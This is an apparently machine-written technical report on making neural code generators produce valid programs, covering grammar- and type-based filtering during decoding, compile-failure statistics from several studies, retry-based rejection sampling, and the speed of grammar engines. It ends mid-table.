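# Valid output from neural code generators: filtering at decoding time or learning the constraints

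## What counts as valid code, and the two ways to get it

A neural code generator is a neural network that writes programs, usually from a request in ordinary language. Most are now large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and source code to predict what comes next. Programming languages have rules that ordinary language lacks: brackets must balance, every name must be declared, and each value must have a type that fits its use. A compiler, which checks a program and translates it into runnable form, can reject a whole file for breaking one rule.

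Generators sometimes break these rules, and engineers have two broad ways to prevent this. They can run a checker alongside the network to block any piece of text that would make it impossible to complete a valid program, which works even if the network never learned the rules. Or they can design or train the network to follow the rules itself.

### How a generator writes a program

A generator writes code one token at a time. A token is a character or short string from a fixed vocabulary, and it need not match a word of the programming language. For example, `width` might be one token, or it might be split into `wid` and `th`. The network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary from the request and the text so far. The software around it picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This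 repeats until the software picks a special end token.

The probability of a whole program is the product of these steps. For a request x and tokens t₁ to tₙ,

P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

Suppose that after `return width` a network assigns probability 0.9 to ` *`, then 0.95 to ` height`, then 0.98 to `;`, so that this ending has probability 0.84. The other 0.16 is spread over every other continuation, including nonsense. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* that models of this kind assign a non-zero probability to every possible snippet of code. Common settings that keep only the most likely tokens at each step remove many bad strings, but they select by probability and ignore the language's rules. As *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026)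 states, a model alone therefore gives no a priori guarantee that its output will be in the target language.

Small error rates per token also compound over the length of a program. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a rule, a 300-token program would contain no violations about 74% of the time. At 0.01% per token, the figure is 97%.

### Four ways to break a function

TypeScript is Microsoft's extension of JavaScript, the language of web pages, with types added. This function computes the area of a rectangle:

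```typescript
function area(width: number, height: number): number {
  return width * height;
}
```

The first line says that the function takes two numbers and returns a number. Four small changes break it, each at a different level.

| Change | Level | Compiler's message |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the final `}` | Syntax | `'}' expected.` |
| `return depth * height;` | Scope | `Cannot find name 'depth'.` |
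| `return width + "x" + height;` | Types | `Type 'string' is not assignable to type 'number'.` |
| `return width + height;` | Behaviour | None |

Syntax is the arrangement of symbols, which a formal grammar can describe. Scope determines which names exist at a given point. The line with `depth` is grammatical, and its fault shows only when it is checked against the declarations. In the type error, the plus sign joins pieces of text, so sides of 3 and 4 give "3x4", although the first line declares that the result is a number. The last version satisfies every rule but adds the sides instead of multiplying them, so it returns 7 instead of 12. A test with sides of 2 and 2 would miss the mistake because both operations give 4.

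Constraints here are rules that a program either satisfies or breaks and that software can check, such as syntax, scope and type rules. A valid program is a finished program that satisfies the stated constraints, though it may still do the wrong thing. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured both validity and correctness on 159 short TypeScript tasks. At their least random setting, the compiler accepted 91.8% of the programs written by Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model (its compile rate), but 35.7% of all its programs passed the tasks' tests (its functional correctness). At least 56% of its programs were therefore valid but wrong.

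Syntax errors are a minor cause of compilation failure in generated programs. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) tested six open models in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* and attributed on average 6% of the TypeScript compilation errors to syntax and 94% to failed type checks, in which they included undeclared names.

By default, the TypeScript compiler produces runnable JavaScript even when it reports a type error, as the official handbook page *The Basics* explains. A setting called `noEmitOnError` prevents this. Because the "3x4" version runs by default, validity has to mean that the compiler reports no errors. That result can also depend on the settings: with the two parameter types deleted, `area` passes under lenient settings and fails under strict ones. TypeScript 6.0, which Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 6.0* (2026) introduced in March, makes strict checking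 the default, according to the software-security company Socket. The same file can therefore become invalid after an upgrade, and a compile rate means little without the compiler's version and settings.

### Completable prefixes

Write L for the set of valid programs. A compiler decides whether a finished text belongs to L. To intervene during writing, a checker has to decide something else: whether an unfinished text can still become a member of L. Such a text is a completable prefix, and Mündler and colleagues define the set of them as

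Lᵖ = { s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L }.

The two tests can give different results on the broken versions of `area`. Without its last brace, the function is an invalid program but a completable prefix, since adding the brace repairs it. The text `return width + "x"` looks like it will cause a type error, but it can still become `return width + "x".length;`, which is valid because the length of a piece of text is a number. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use a similar case, `1 + myString`, in *ChopChop* to show why fragments are hard to judge. After the semicolon in `return width + "x" + height;`, no further text can fix the type error.

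The undeclared name may still turn out to be valid, because TypeScript lets a function mention a constant declared further down the file. Adding `const depth = 3;` below the function would fix this, so the error becomes final only when the file ends. An ordinary compiler doesn't help here, because it expects a whole program and would report the missing brace every time.

### Sound and complete filters

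A filter applies the prefix test at every step and forbids any token that would make the prefix impossible to complete. Researchers call this constrained decoding. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) describes a common form, in which the filter computes a mask, a list of allowed and forbidden tokens. It sets the probabilities of the forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. For example, if a network at `return width` gave 0.6 to ` *`, 0.3 to `)` and 0.1 to ` +`, the filter would forbid `)` because there is no open bracket to close. The probability of ` *` would then rise to 0.86 and that of ` +` to 0.14.

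Mündler and colleagues prove by induction that this works. The text starts out completable, and every token that passes the check keeps it so. The end token passes only if the text is already a valid program, so any finished output is in L. The loop always has a legal token available, because an unfinished completable prefix has at least one possible next character and vocabularies contain all the common single characters. The proof doesn't depend on the network's quality. It holds even for a network with random weights, though its programs would be useless and it might never finish one.

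The proof assumes a prefix test that matches the language, but most real tests only approximate it. Let F be the set of finished programs that a filter allows.

- A filter is sound if F ⊆ L: every finished output is valid.
- A filter is complete if L ⊆ F: it never blocks a valid program.

A filter that checks only TypeScript's grammar is unsound because it lets through both the `depth` version and the "3x4" version of `area`, although it blocks nothing valid. The type-checking filter that Mündler and colleagues built is incomplete because it requires a declared return type on every function. TypeScript can infer that `area` returns a number, so deleting the last `: number` from the first line leaves a valid program that the filter blocks. Mündler and colleagues added this requirement because they found that generated code without such annotations often failed to compile.

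Soundness and completeness both depend on the target. Biagiola and colleagues give the example of two versions of Java, where the newer compiler accepts all code written for the older one. If the program must compile under Java 8, a filter for Java 25 is complete but unsound. A Java 8 filter used on a Java 25 project is sound but incomplete.

For grammars, a filter can be both sound and complete. Types are harder, and for the TypeScript problem that Nagy and colleagues tackle, no prefix test can be both. Their filter keeps every completable prefix but lets some dead ends through, so they check the whole program before returning it. Finished outputs are still valid, but the generator wastes search when it has to back out of a dead end. Li and colleagues changed the language instead. Their sLua, a simplified and strongly typed variant of the scripting language Lua, is regular enough for a filter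 to admit all valid programs and no others.

Papers in this field don't all use "sound" and "complete" the same way. *SynCode* (2024), which presents a tool for enforcing grammars, calls a filter "sound" if it keeps every valid token and "complete" if it rejects every invalid one. This report uses the two terms the other way around.

### Enforcing the rules or learning them

In their survey, Allamanis and colleagues illustrate the two approaches with two early models. Maddison and Tarlow's model tracks which variables are in scope and filters out all others. Allamanis and colleagues write that such filtering "always produces correct code", whether or not the network learned the rule in training. "Correct" is too strong, because the filter enforces only one kind of rule, and they acknowledge in the same survey that no model at the time wrote code that always parsed, compiled and ran. They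 contrast Maddison and Tarlow's model with the Neural Attribute Machines of Amodio and colleagues, which are considerably more complex networks meant to learn such constraints instead of having them imposed on the output.

The survey's general discussion compares building structure into a model with generic learning. Generic methods are well understood and seldom need much effort or expertise to apply. Models with built-in knowledge of the problem usually perform better with less data, but somebody has to design and debug them by hand, sometimes for a single problem. This comparison is about network design, but the same tradeoff is more extreme for a filter, which needs no training examples of a rule, so all the effort goes into design.

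Writing a filter can take a lot of work. The TypeScript filter by Mündler and colleagues is 11,249 lines of Python and covers only part of the language. Rust has unusually strict compile-time rules, and its compiler-related code alone exceeds 600,000 lines. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues consider it impractical to reproduce such a compiler's behaviour in a prefix checker. A filter also needs the network's full table of next-token probabilities, which companies that sell access to their strongest models generally withhold.

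Generators now learn from far more code than they did in 2017, so the survey's argument about data applies mainly where code is scarce. Mündler and colleagues cite an evaluation of models from 2024 and early 2025 on difficult programming tasks, in which 18% to 39% of Rust programs failed to compile, as did 40% to 60% of programs in OCaml and Haskell, two languages that are rare in training data. Those models are old now and their failure rates are a poor guide to current ones, but the higher rates for OCaml and Haskell fit the survey's argument.

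The two approaches also offer different kinds of assurance. For a learned constraint, a rule that a network follows because of its training, the assurance is a frequency measured on a sample. If a generator writes 1,000 programs and all of them compile, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. That figure applies only to requests like the ones in the sample, and a new library, a longer task or another round of training can change it.

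A filter provably yields valid code, for any request and any network, if its checker is sound for the language actually in use and generation finishes. Either condition can fail in practice. A generator can keep adding digits to a number until it reaches its limit on tokens or time without breaking a rule, because each prefix can still be completed into valid code. When Biagiola and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2B with the TypeScript type filter, 3.4% of attempts at the least random setting hit the 1,000-token limit and another 3.0% hit the 300-second limit; without the filter, only 0.1% hit either. The compile rate was 90.7% with the filter, slightly below the 91.8% without it. Across their experiments with this filter, 0.69% of outputs were invalid for reasons other than a timeout, which a sound filter would have prevented.

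## Measuring which rules a generator breaks, and when retrying is enough

A filter can only prevent violations of the rules it checks. A grammar filter does little for a generator whose main error is calling library functions that don't exist, so it helps to find out which rules a generator breaks before choosing a remedy. This can be done by generating a large sample of programs, compiling them all and sorting the failures by cause. The prompts, the sampling settings and the compiler's version and options should match those of the finished system.

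Different causes need different remedies. (An import, in the table, is a line that makes a library's names available to a program.)

| Fault | Example | Possible prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing brace, or Python's `if x > 0:` in a language that requires parentheses | Grammar filter |
| Names | An undeclared variable, or a library function that doesn't exist | Filter that tracks declarations and libraries |
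| Types | Text where a function promises a number | Type-checking filter |
| Missing imports | C++ code that uses `uint32_t` without `#include <cstdint>` | Adding standard imports automatically, or a name filter |
| Test setup | A function that needs the rest of its project to compile | Repairing the setup |

One mistake can cause many failures. *RoadmapBench* (2026) tests coding agents on 115 long tasks based on version upgrades of real software. In one task, GPT-5.4 wrote an import in the wrong form, which stopped the whole package from loading and made all five subtasks fail. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this kind of double counting because they classify each failed program by the compiler's first message. The cause of that message may be elsewhere in the file.

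### Failure rates by language and model

Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *PROBE*, had six models attempt 1,651 programming-contest problems five times each in several languages. These are the shares of programs that didn't compile:

| Model | Java | C++ | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2% | 3% | 7% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2% | 7% | 3% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 4% | 11% | 9% | 24% |
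| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 7% | 11% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7% | 13% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18% | 26% | 25% | 42% |

The choice of language affects the four small open models much more than the two commercial ones. Training matters too, since Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, which specialises in code, fails far less often than the general-purpose model of the same size. All six models are now old.

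The best recent figure for a frontier model comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested eight models in September 2026 on 301 tasks in Structured Text, a language for programming factory controllers. On a single attempt, 96.7% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 90.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.2 reached 89.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next came last with 69.1%. Across all eight models, the compile rate fell from 90.8% on tasks where the reference solution had at most 20 lines to 72.7% where it had more than 80.

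Compile failures also occur in Java, which is much more widely used than Structured Text. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rewrite 352 working Java files and told them that the result had to compile. The rewrites failed to compile for 10 files (2.8%) with GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, 39 (11.1%) with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 54 (15.3%) with Claude Haiku 4.5.

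Agents in *RoadmapBench* can run and correct their code, so the build errors it reports are those that remained after the agents had a chance to fix them. Build errors account for 5 of Claude Opus 4.7's 136 failed subtasks, 55 of GPT-5.4's 214 and 116 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 303. Given the models' pass rates, that is roughly 1%, 12% and 21% of all subtasks. Invalid code was therefore a minor problem for Opus 4.7, and more than half of its failures were implementation errors such as wrong formulas.

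GPT-5.5's results on Structured Text support the same conclusion. Ten of its 301 programs didn't compile, and another 37 compiled but failed the behavioural check. Making every program compile could therefore have fixed at most 10 of the 47 failures.

### Which failures a grammar filter would catch

A compile rate alone isn't enough to choose a remedy. *Beyond Pass Rate* (Arefin, 2026) collected 325,343 attempts at problems from the coding site LeetCode by nine small open models in 12 languages. Compile errors made up 63.25% of the unsuccessful submissions. That figure measures how common compile errors are, but without a breakdown by cause, we can't tell whether a grammar filter would help.

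In widely used languages, a grammar filter often wouldn't catch the errors that code generators make. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, used a language model to classify the errors of seven models. Missing imports made up 56.6% of the 6,706 compilation errors in C++, 35.5% in C, 20.5% in Rust and 8.1% in Java. A C++ file without its imports is still grammatical, so a grammar filter would let these errors through.

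The C++ figure also depends on the model. Missing imports were 532 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 C++ errors, but only one of the 102 made by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A script that adds the standard import lines to every file might have fixed most of Gemini's C++ errors. In Rust, type mismatches were the largest group, at 43.4% of errors, and another 16.7% broke Rust's rules on which part of a program owns a piece of data. The study has no figure for syntax errors because that category was removed from its classification.

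In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for a total of 240 Rust programs that encrypt data. Only 56 compiled. Of the 184 failures, 41.3% called library functions that don't exist, 28.6% had type errors, 18.5% used types that lacked a required capability and 11.6% had unresolved imports. None of these are grammar errors. *Repository-Level Solidity Code Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. The models' code usually parsed but often failed to compile, mainly because it didn't correctly resolve references to other files in the project.

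Syntax errors can account for a larger share of compile failures in less common languages. Chen and colleagues classified 146 compile failures in Structured Text code from five models. Malformed statements, declarations and expressions made up 99 of them, while type errors and invalid variable references made up 14% each. A grammar filter could have helped with up to 68% of these failures, compared with the 6% that Mündler and colleagues attributed to syntax in TypeScript.

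Cangjie, a language for writing HarmonyOS apps, is the extreme case. It was released in 2024, so little Cangjie code exists to train on. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 248 tasks. When the models worked from a plain description of the task, 83.9% of the failed programs contained syntax from another language, such as Python's `for i in range(n)`. Only 5.2% of GPT-5's programs compiled.

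A grammar filter could rescue at most 83.9% of those failures, because a syntax error can hide other errors. Cheng and colleagues also tried adding a 2,146-token summary of Cangjie's syntax to the prompt, and GPT-5's compile rate rose to 58.1%. Across the six models, failures from foreign syntax fell by roughly 900, from about 1,190 to 280, but the total number of failures fell by only 470. Library errors rose from about 175 to 327 and type errors from about 37 to 154, as programs that had previously failed on syntax now failed on something else. The summary, as a prompt, did not guarantee valid syntax, but a filter would expose hidden errors in the same way.

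### Faults in the test setup

Some compile failures come from the evaluation rather than the generator. Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, asked three small open models to repair 203 C and C++ functions with security flaws. Only 3.3% to 5.5% of the patches compiled, depending on the model, but the evaluation itself caused about 64% of the failures.

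Missing context caused the largest group of failures, about 44%. The evaluation compiled each function on its own, without the project that defined its types and helper functions, and the automatically generated stand-ins didn't always work. Another 15% to 19% occurred because dataset preparation had stripped the return type from some functions. Malformed C, which a grammar filter would target, made up only 18% to 19%.

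The share of failures from the setup was almost the same for all three models (64.1%, 64.7% and 64.9%), even though the largest has nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest. When a category's share of failures stays about the same across models, the setup is a likely cause.

Compiler settings can have just as large an effect. When Nepal and colleagues recompiled the same patches under an older version of the C standard, which permits functions without a return type, the compile rate rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7. For the largest model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, it rose from 3.3% to 8.9%.

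Newer benchmarks have setup faults too. *RoadmapBench* reports repairing 45 of its 115 tasks because of problems such as missing instructions, overly strict tests and missing dependencies. After the repairs, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved rose from 19.1% to 30.4%. In the Cangjie study, 9% to 10% of the failures with the syntax summary were duplicate definitions, typically because the model wrote its own `main` function when the test program already had one.

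A good safeguard is to run working, human-written programs through the same pipeline, as Cheng and colleagues did with their reference solutions. If these programs fail, the pipeline needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions about the model.

### What a sample can show

Suppose that a generator writes n programs and all of them compile. If its true failure rate is q and the runs are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

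(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, which gives q ≈ 3/n. For 1,000 runs, this is the 0.3% limit given in the previous section. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. Failure rates estimated from samples with some failures are uncertain too. GPT-5.5's 10 failures in 301 Structured Text tasks are compatible with a true rate between about 1.8% and 6.0%.

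These calculations require independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same prompt are not independent draws from the full range of requests. Nepal and colleagues collected 15 patches for each of 203 functions from each model, or 3,045 patches per model. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, they found a compile rate of 3.3%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 5.9% calculated by resampling whole functions. If all the patches had been independent, the interval would have been about 2.7% to 4.0%. About 230 independent patches would give an interval as wide as the one they found, which is little more than one patch per function.

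The problem is worse when the model always picks the most probable token. Elsayed and colleagues generated ten programs for each combination of model, task and prompt at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness. The ten programs may be nearly identical, in which case they show little more than one would.

### Checking the program and trying again

The simplest remedy for invalid code is to compile each finished program, discard it if it fails and run the generator again with the same prompt. If the compiler and its settings match those of the final system, this procedure is sound and complete. It also works with commercial models that don't expose token probabilities, but it can't guarantee that a valid program will ever appear.

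Let p be the probability that one run produces a valid program for a given prompt. The expected number of tries, E, includes the first try, and with probability 1 − p the process starts over:

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, so E = 1/p.

If each try is valid with probability p, then k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.9, the generator needs 1.11 tries on average, and three tries all fail with probability 0.1³, or once in 1,000 prompts. That would be good enough for many uses, and it takes 11% more generation than a single try.

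A generator that compiles on 90% of first tries might have a 90% chance on every prompt, or it might always succeed on 90% of the prompts and always fail on the other 10%. In the second case, 10% of the prompts would still have no valid program after 300 tries. Most real generators fall somewhere in between. Any variation between prompts makes repeated failure more common than it would be if every prompt had the average chance of success. If p is a prompt's chance of success on each try, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the average of this across prompts is never smaller than its value at the average p.

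Data from Chen and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Across their eight models, 84.9% of programs compiled on the first attempt. They then generated five candidates per task and kept the first one that passed the compiler's initial check, without giving the model any error messages. This raised the compile rate only to 92.2%. About 187 of the 2,408 combinations of task and model, roughly half of the initial failures, still had no compiling program after four more tries. If every task had been equally hard for a given model, only about one combination would have remained.

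The Cangjie results show a similar pattern for functional correctness, where tests rather than the compiler decide which attempt to keep. With the syntax summary, GPT-5 solved 64.0% of the tasks that asked for a single function on one attempt, and 96.3% with ten attempts. On tasks that asked for a whole class, a larger unit with several functions, it solved 23.8% on one attempt and 42.9% with ten. If every class task had had the same 23.8% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts should have solved about 93%.

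A model may fail on some prompts however many times it tries. In the encryption study, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder each wrote 40 programs for the ChaCha20-Poly1305 algorithm, and none compiled. (The published table gives the total as 60, but the study's design produces 40.) With the other algorithm and one of the prompts, all ten of GPT-4o's programs compiled. Retrying won't help if the model doesn't know the library, but a different prompt or access to the documentation might.

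To find out which situation applies, a builder can run several attempts per prompt and count the prompts on which every attempt fails. Ten attempts at each of 200 prompts show this much better than one attempt at each of 2,000, although the larger set of prompts gives a more precise overall failure rate.

Retrying also takes many attempts when p is low. At GPT-5's original 5.2% on Cangjie, a valid program would take an average of 19 tries even if all tasks were equally hard. At the 58.1% GPT-5 reached with the syntax summary, it would take 1.7, so improving the prompt should come first. Longer programs also need more tries, and each failure discards the whole program. At the earlier example's error rate of 0.1% per token, a 3,000-token program is valid only 5% of the time, so getting a valid one would take about 20 tries and 60,000 tokens.

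### Why discarding doesn't favour some valid programs over others

Retrying has one property that filters often lack: it leaves the relative probabilities of valid programs unchanged. Suppose that for some prompt a network writes program A with probability 0.6, program B with probability 0.3 and something invalid with probability 0.1. The procedure can return A on the first try, on the second after one failure, and so on:

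0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1² × 0.6 + … = 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67.

The same calculation for B gives 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, so A is still twice as likely as B. In general, the procedure returns a valid program y with probability P(y)/p, where P(y) is its original probability. Every valid program's probability is divided by the same p, so the ratios between them don't change. Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. A limit on the number of tries doesn't affect the ratios, though it leaves some chance of returning nothing.

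This holds only if each try is a new random draw with the same prompt and settings. Adding the compiler's error message to the prompt changes the probabilities, and a generator that always picks the most probable token should produce the same invalid program again. The result also applies to each prompt separately. Across a workload, prompts that never produce a valid program drop out, so the finished programs will come disproportionately from easier tasks.

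## Building a filter from a grammar

A filter blocks a bad token and keeps the text written so far, whereas retrying discards the whole program because of that one token. The most common kind of filter enforces a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building larger pieces of code from smaller ones. One rule might define a block as an opening brace, any number of statements and a closing brace. Because a statement can contain a block, such rules allow nesting to any depth. Context-free grammars cover most of a programming language's syntax, but checking names and types requires a different kind of filter.

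### The filtering loop

The filter runs a parser, a program that checks text against a grammar, alongside the network. An incremental parser reads the text piece by piece and remembers its position in the grammar, so it never has to start again from the beginning. Each step of the loop works like this:

1. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The parser works out the mask.
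3. The software sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which gives it probability zero, and rescales the rest.
4. The software picks one of the remaining tokens.
5. If it picked the end token, it returns the program. Otherwise the parser reads the new token and the loop starts again.

The network and the parser don't need each other's results until step 3, so they can work at the same time.

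Write x for the text so far and, as before, L for the set of valid programs. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the mask with one rule for ordinary tokens and another for the end token:

- The mask allows an ordinary token v if x followed by v is a completable prefix.
- The mask allows the end token only if x itself is in L.

If s(v) is the network's score for token v and A is the set of allowed tokens, each token in A gets the probability

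q(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w in A.

### Why every finished output is valid

The induction proof from the first section applies directly to this mask, and *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a short version for grammars. The text is completable at the start, each allowed token keeps it completable, and the loop stops only when the text is in L.

The check on the end token is enough to make finished outputs valid. The other checks keep the loop out of dead ends.

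As before, the guarantee requires a sound parser and access to the network's token scores. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee does not cover termination or the meaning of the program.

A filter can ensure that a program is finished within the token limit by tracking the minimum number of tokens needed to complete it and blocking any choice that would leave too few. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) presents an engine (software that computes masks) whose outputs stay valid under any feasible limit.

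### An example with brackets

Take a language whose programs are balanced strings of round brackets, such as `(())` and `()()`, and a model with five tokens: `(`, `)`, `))`, `()` and END. These are the masks after three different texts:

| Text so far | `(` | `)` | `))` | `()` | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| `((` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `()` | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

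The token `))` is invalid after `(` because only one bracket is open, but after `((` it closes both brackets and completes the program. If the limit left room for only one more token before END after `((`, a filter that tracked the limit would allow only `))`.

Whether `))` is legal depends on the nesting depth, which no finite table of parser states can track. Suppose a table has k states, each with one fixed mask, and is given the texts made of 1, 2, …, k + 1 opening brackets. There are more texts than states, so two of them, with m and n brackets, must end in the same state. Adding m closing brackets to each completes the first text but not the second. The table is still in the same state for both, so its mask either allows END for both or forbids it for both, which is wrong for one of them.

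Parsers solve this with a stack, a list that gains an entry when a bracket opens and loses one when it closes. A finite set of states combined with a stack is called a pushdown automaton.

Limiting the depth makes a finite table possible, but the table quickly becomes huge. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, prove that for g kinds of bracket nested up to d deep, the smallest such table has

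1 + (1 + g + g² + … + gᵈ) states.

Each possible stack needs its own state because each needs a different sequence of closing brackets, and one more state handles invalid text. With round, square and curly brackets nested up to ten deep, that makes 88,574 states.

### When tokens and symbols don't match

Compilers usually read code in two stages. A lexer groups characters into symbols such as names, numbers and operators, and a parser then checks how the symbols fit together. A language model's tokens need not match these symbols, so one token can hold part of a name, like `wid`, or two symbols, like `);`. Some tokens hold only part of a character, which lexers that expect whole characters can't process.

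The end of an unfinished text can also be ambiguous. After `+`, another `+` would turn the symbol into `++`, so the lexer has to wait for the next character. Lexers normally take the longest match, which causes trouble in Java. In `List<List<T>>`, the final `>>` closes two brackets, but a longest-match lexer reads it as a bit-shift operator. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) lists this as a limitation of its engine, GreatGramma. The Java grammar used in its tests, taken from the SynCode project, leaves out such types.

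The simplest way to handle the mismatch is to append each candidate token to the text in turn and run the parser. According to *GRID* (2026), which presents a filter for the database language SQL, this requires parsing the whole text once per candidate token at every step. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and Gemma 3 has 262,145, so most engines do much of the work before generation starts.

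**SynCode** builds a table that links lexer states and short sequences of symbols to masks. During generation, the parser lists the sequences that could come next, and the engine merges their masks. Building the table is slow because the table includes sequences that no token could produce. The engine also looks only a fixed number of symbols ahead. According to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), this lets some invalid tokens through. Park and colleagues found that SynCode also blocked valid tokens in Go. Both criticisms come from developers of rival engines.

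According to *XGrammar-2* (2026), **XGrammar** stores lists of tokens that are always legal, never legal or dependent on the stack, so that it can skip most of the vocabulary during generation. In the bracket language, `(`, `)` and `()` are always legal inside an open bracket, END is never legal there, and only `))` depends on the stack.

GreatGramma first works out which sequences of symbols each token can produce from each lexer state. Many tokens produce the same sequence (thousands of tokens made of letters can continue a name, for example), so the parser tests each sequence once rather than every token. Before generation, the engine sorts the sequences by whether their validity depends on the parser's stack. If the parser accepts a sequence starting with an empty stack, it will accept that sequence with any stack, because it never needs the deeper entries. If it rejects a sequence even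 after the engine removes all stack conditions from the grammar, it will always reject that sequence. The parser has to check only the remaining sequences during generation.

**Parser stack classification**, which Li and colleagues presented in August 2026, removes this remaining work. They prove that for any token, a finite-state machine can decide whether the token is legal by reading the stack. Their engine combines the machines for all tokens into one and computes a mask in advance for each of its end states. During generation, the engine reads the stack once and looks up the mask.

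In the bracket language, this machine never needs to read more than two stack entries. The three masks in the table above correspond to an empty stack, a stack with one entry and a stack with two or more. The number of masks is therefore finite, even though the stack can grow without limit. The method requires a deterministic grammar, in which the parser never has to choose between two readings. Li and colleagues think most programming languages meet this requirement.

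### Preparation time and speed

Processing a grammar before generation can save a lot of time on each token. Park and colleagues compared engines on the simplified Java grammar with Llama 3's vocabulary. Outlines, an engine that tests each token during generation, prepared the grammar in 2.5 seconds but took 13.7 seconds per token. SynCode took 38 minutes to prepare and 49 milliseconds per token. GreatGramma took 2.8 minutes to prepare and 25 milliseconds per token.

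Li and colleagues ran a later comparison on a server with Intel Xeon Gold 6348 processors, using a single processor thread. They also took their Java grammar from SynCode and used Llama 3's vocabulary. Their JSON tests used 1,000 schemas, which specify the fields a piece of data must have. (JSON is a common text format for exchanging data.) These are the average times to compute one mask:

| Engine | Java | JSON schemas |
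|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 310 ms | 26 ms |
| GreatGramma | 21 ms | 8.6 ms |
| LLGuidance | 1.4 ms | 0.073 ms |
| Parser stack classification | 0.0024 ms | 0.0023 ms |

LLGuidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so that rejecting one token also rejects every longer token that starts with it. It is the fastest of the earlier engines, but parser stack classification was more than 500 times faster on Java.

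How much that difference matters depends on how long the network takes to produce each token. In *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), Geng, Cooper and colleagues measured about 15 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.1 8B running without a filter on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. At that speed, LLGuidance's 1.4 milliseconds would add less than 10%, even if the engine and the network ran one after the other. XGrammar's 310 milliseconds would make generation about 20 times slower.

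Servers usually process many requests together, and each request needs its own mask. For a batch of 256 requests, a single thread would need about 350 milliseconds per step with LLGuidance and 0.6 milliseconds with parser stack classification. These estimates agree with the throughput that Li and colleagues measured on an A100 with models of 270 million to 7 billion parameters. Generation with parser stack classification was nearly as fast as unfiltered generation. Its speed advantage over LLGuidance grew with batch size and shrank with larger models, which spend more time on each token.

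This approach needs a lot of time and memory for preparation. With Llama 3's vocabulary, Java took 7.8 minutes and 41 GiB of memory, and SQL took 78 minutes and 255 GiB. Compared with LLGuidance, the time saved during generation with Llama 3.2 1B made up for the Java preparation after about two and a half minutes, and for the SQL preparation after 47 minutes. The preparation is done only once for each combination of grammar and vocabulary, and the stored result for Java takes up 13 MiB, so one developer can prepare it for everyone else. An application that receives a new grammar with every request would do better with an engine that needs little preparation.

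A filter can even make generation faster. When a JSON schema fixes the name of the next field, only one continuation is legal, and the engine can write it without running the network. In tests by Geng and colleagues, the Guidance engine reduced the time per token on function-call schemas from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* uses the same idea on a laptop-class chip, the Apple M2 Pro, where its engine finished 18 JSON jobs in 3.83 seconds and LLGuidance took 6.12 seconds. Program code has fewer places where only one continuation is legal, so it should gain less.

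### Engines support only part of a constraint language

Engines often fail to enforce the whole constraint. Geng and colleagues tested six of them on about 10,000 real JSON schemas. They counted how many schemas each engine accepted without an error, and how many led to a valid output. The table shows results for schemas from GitHub, where easy ones have 10 to 30 fields and hard ones have 100 to 500.

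| Engine | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
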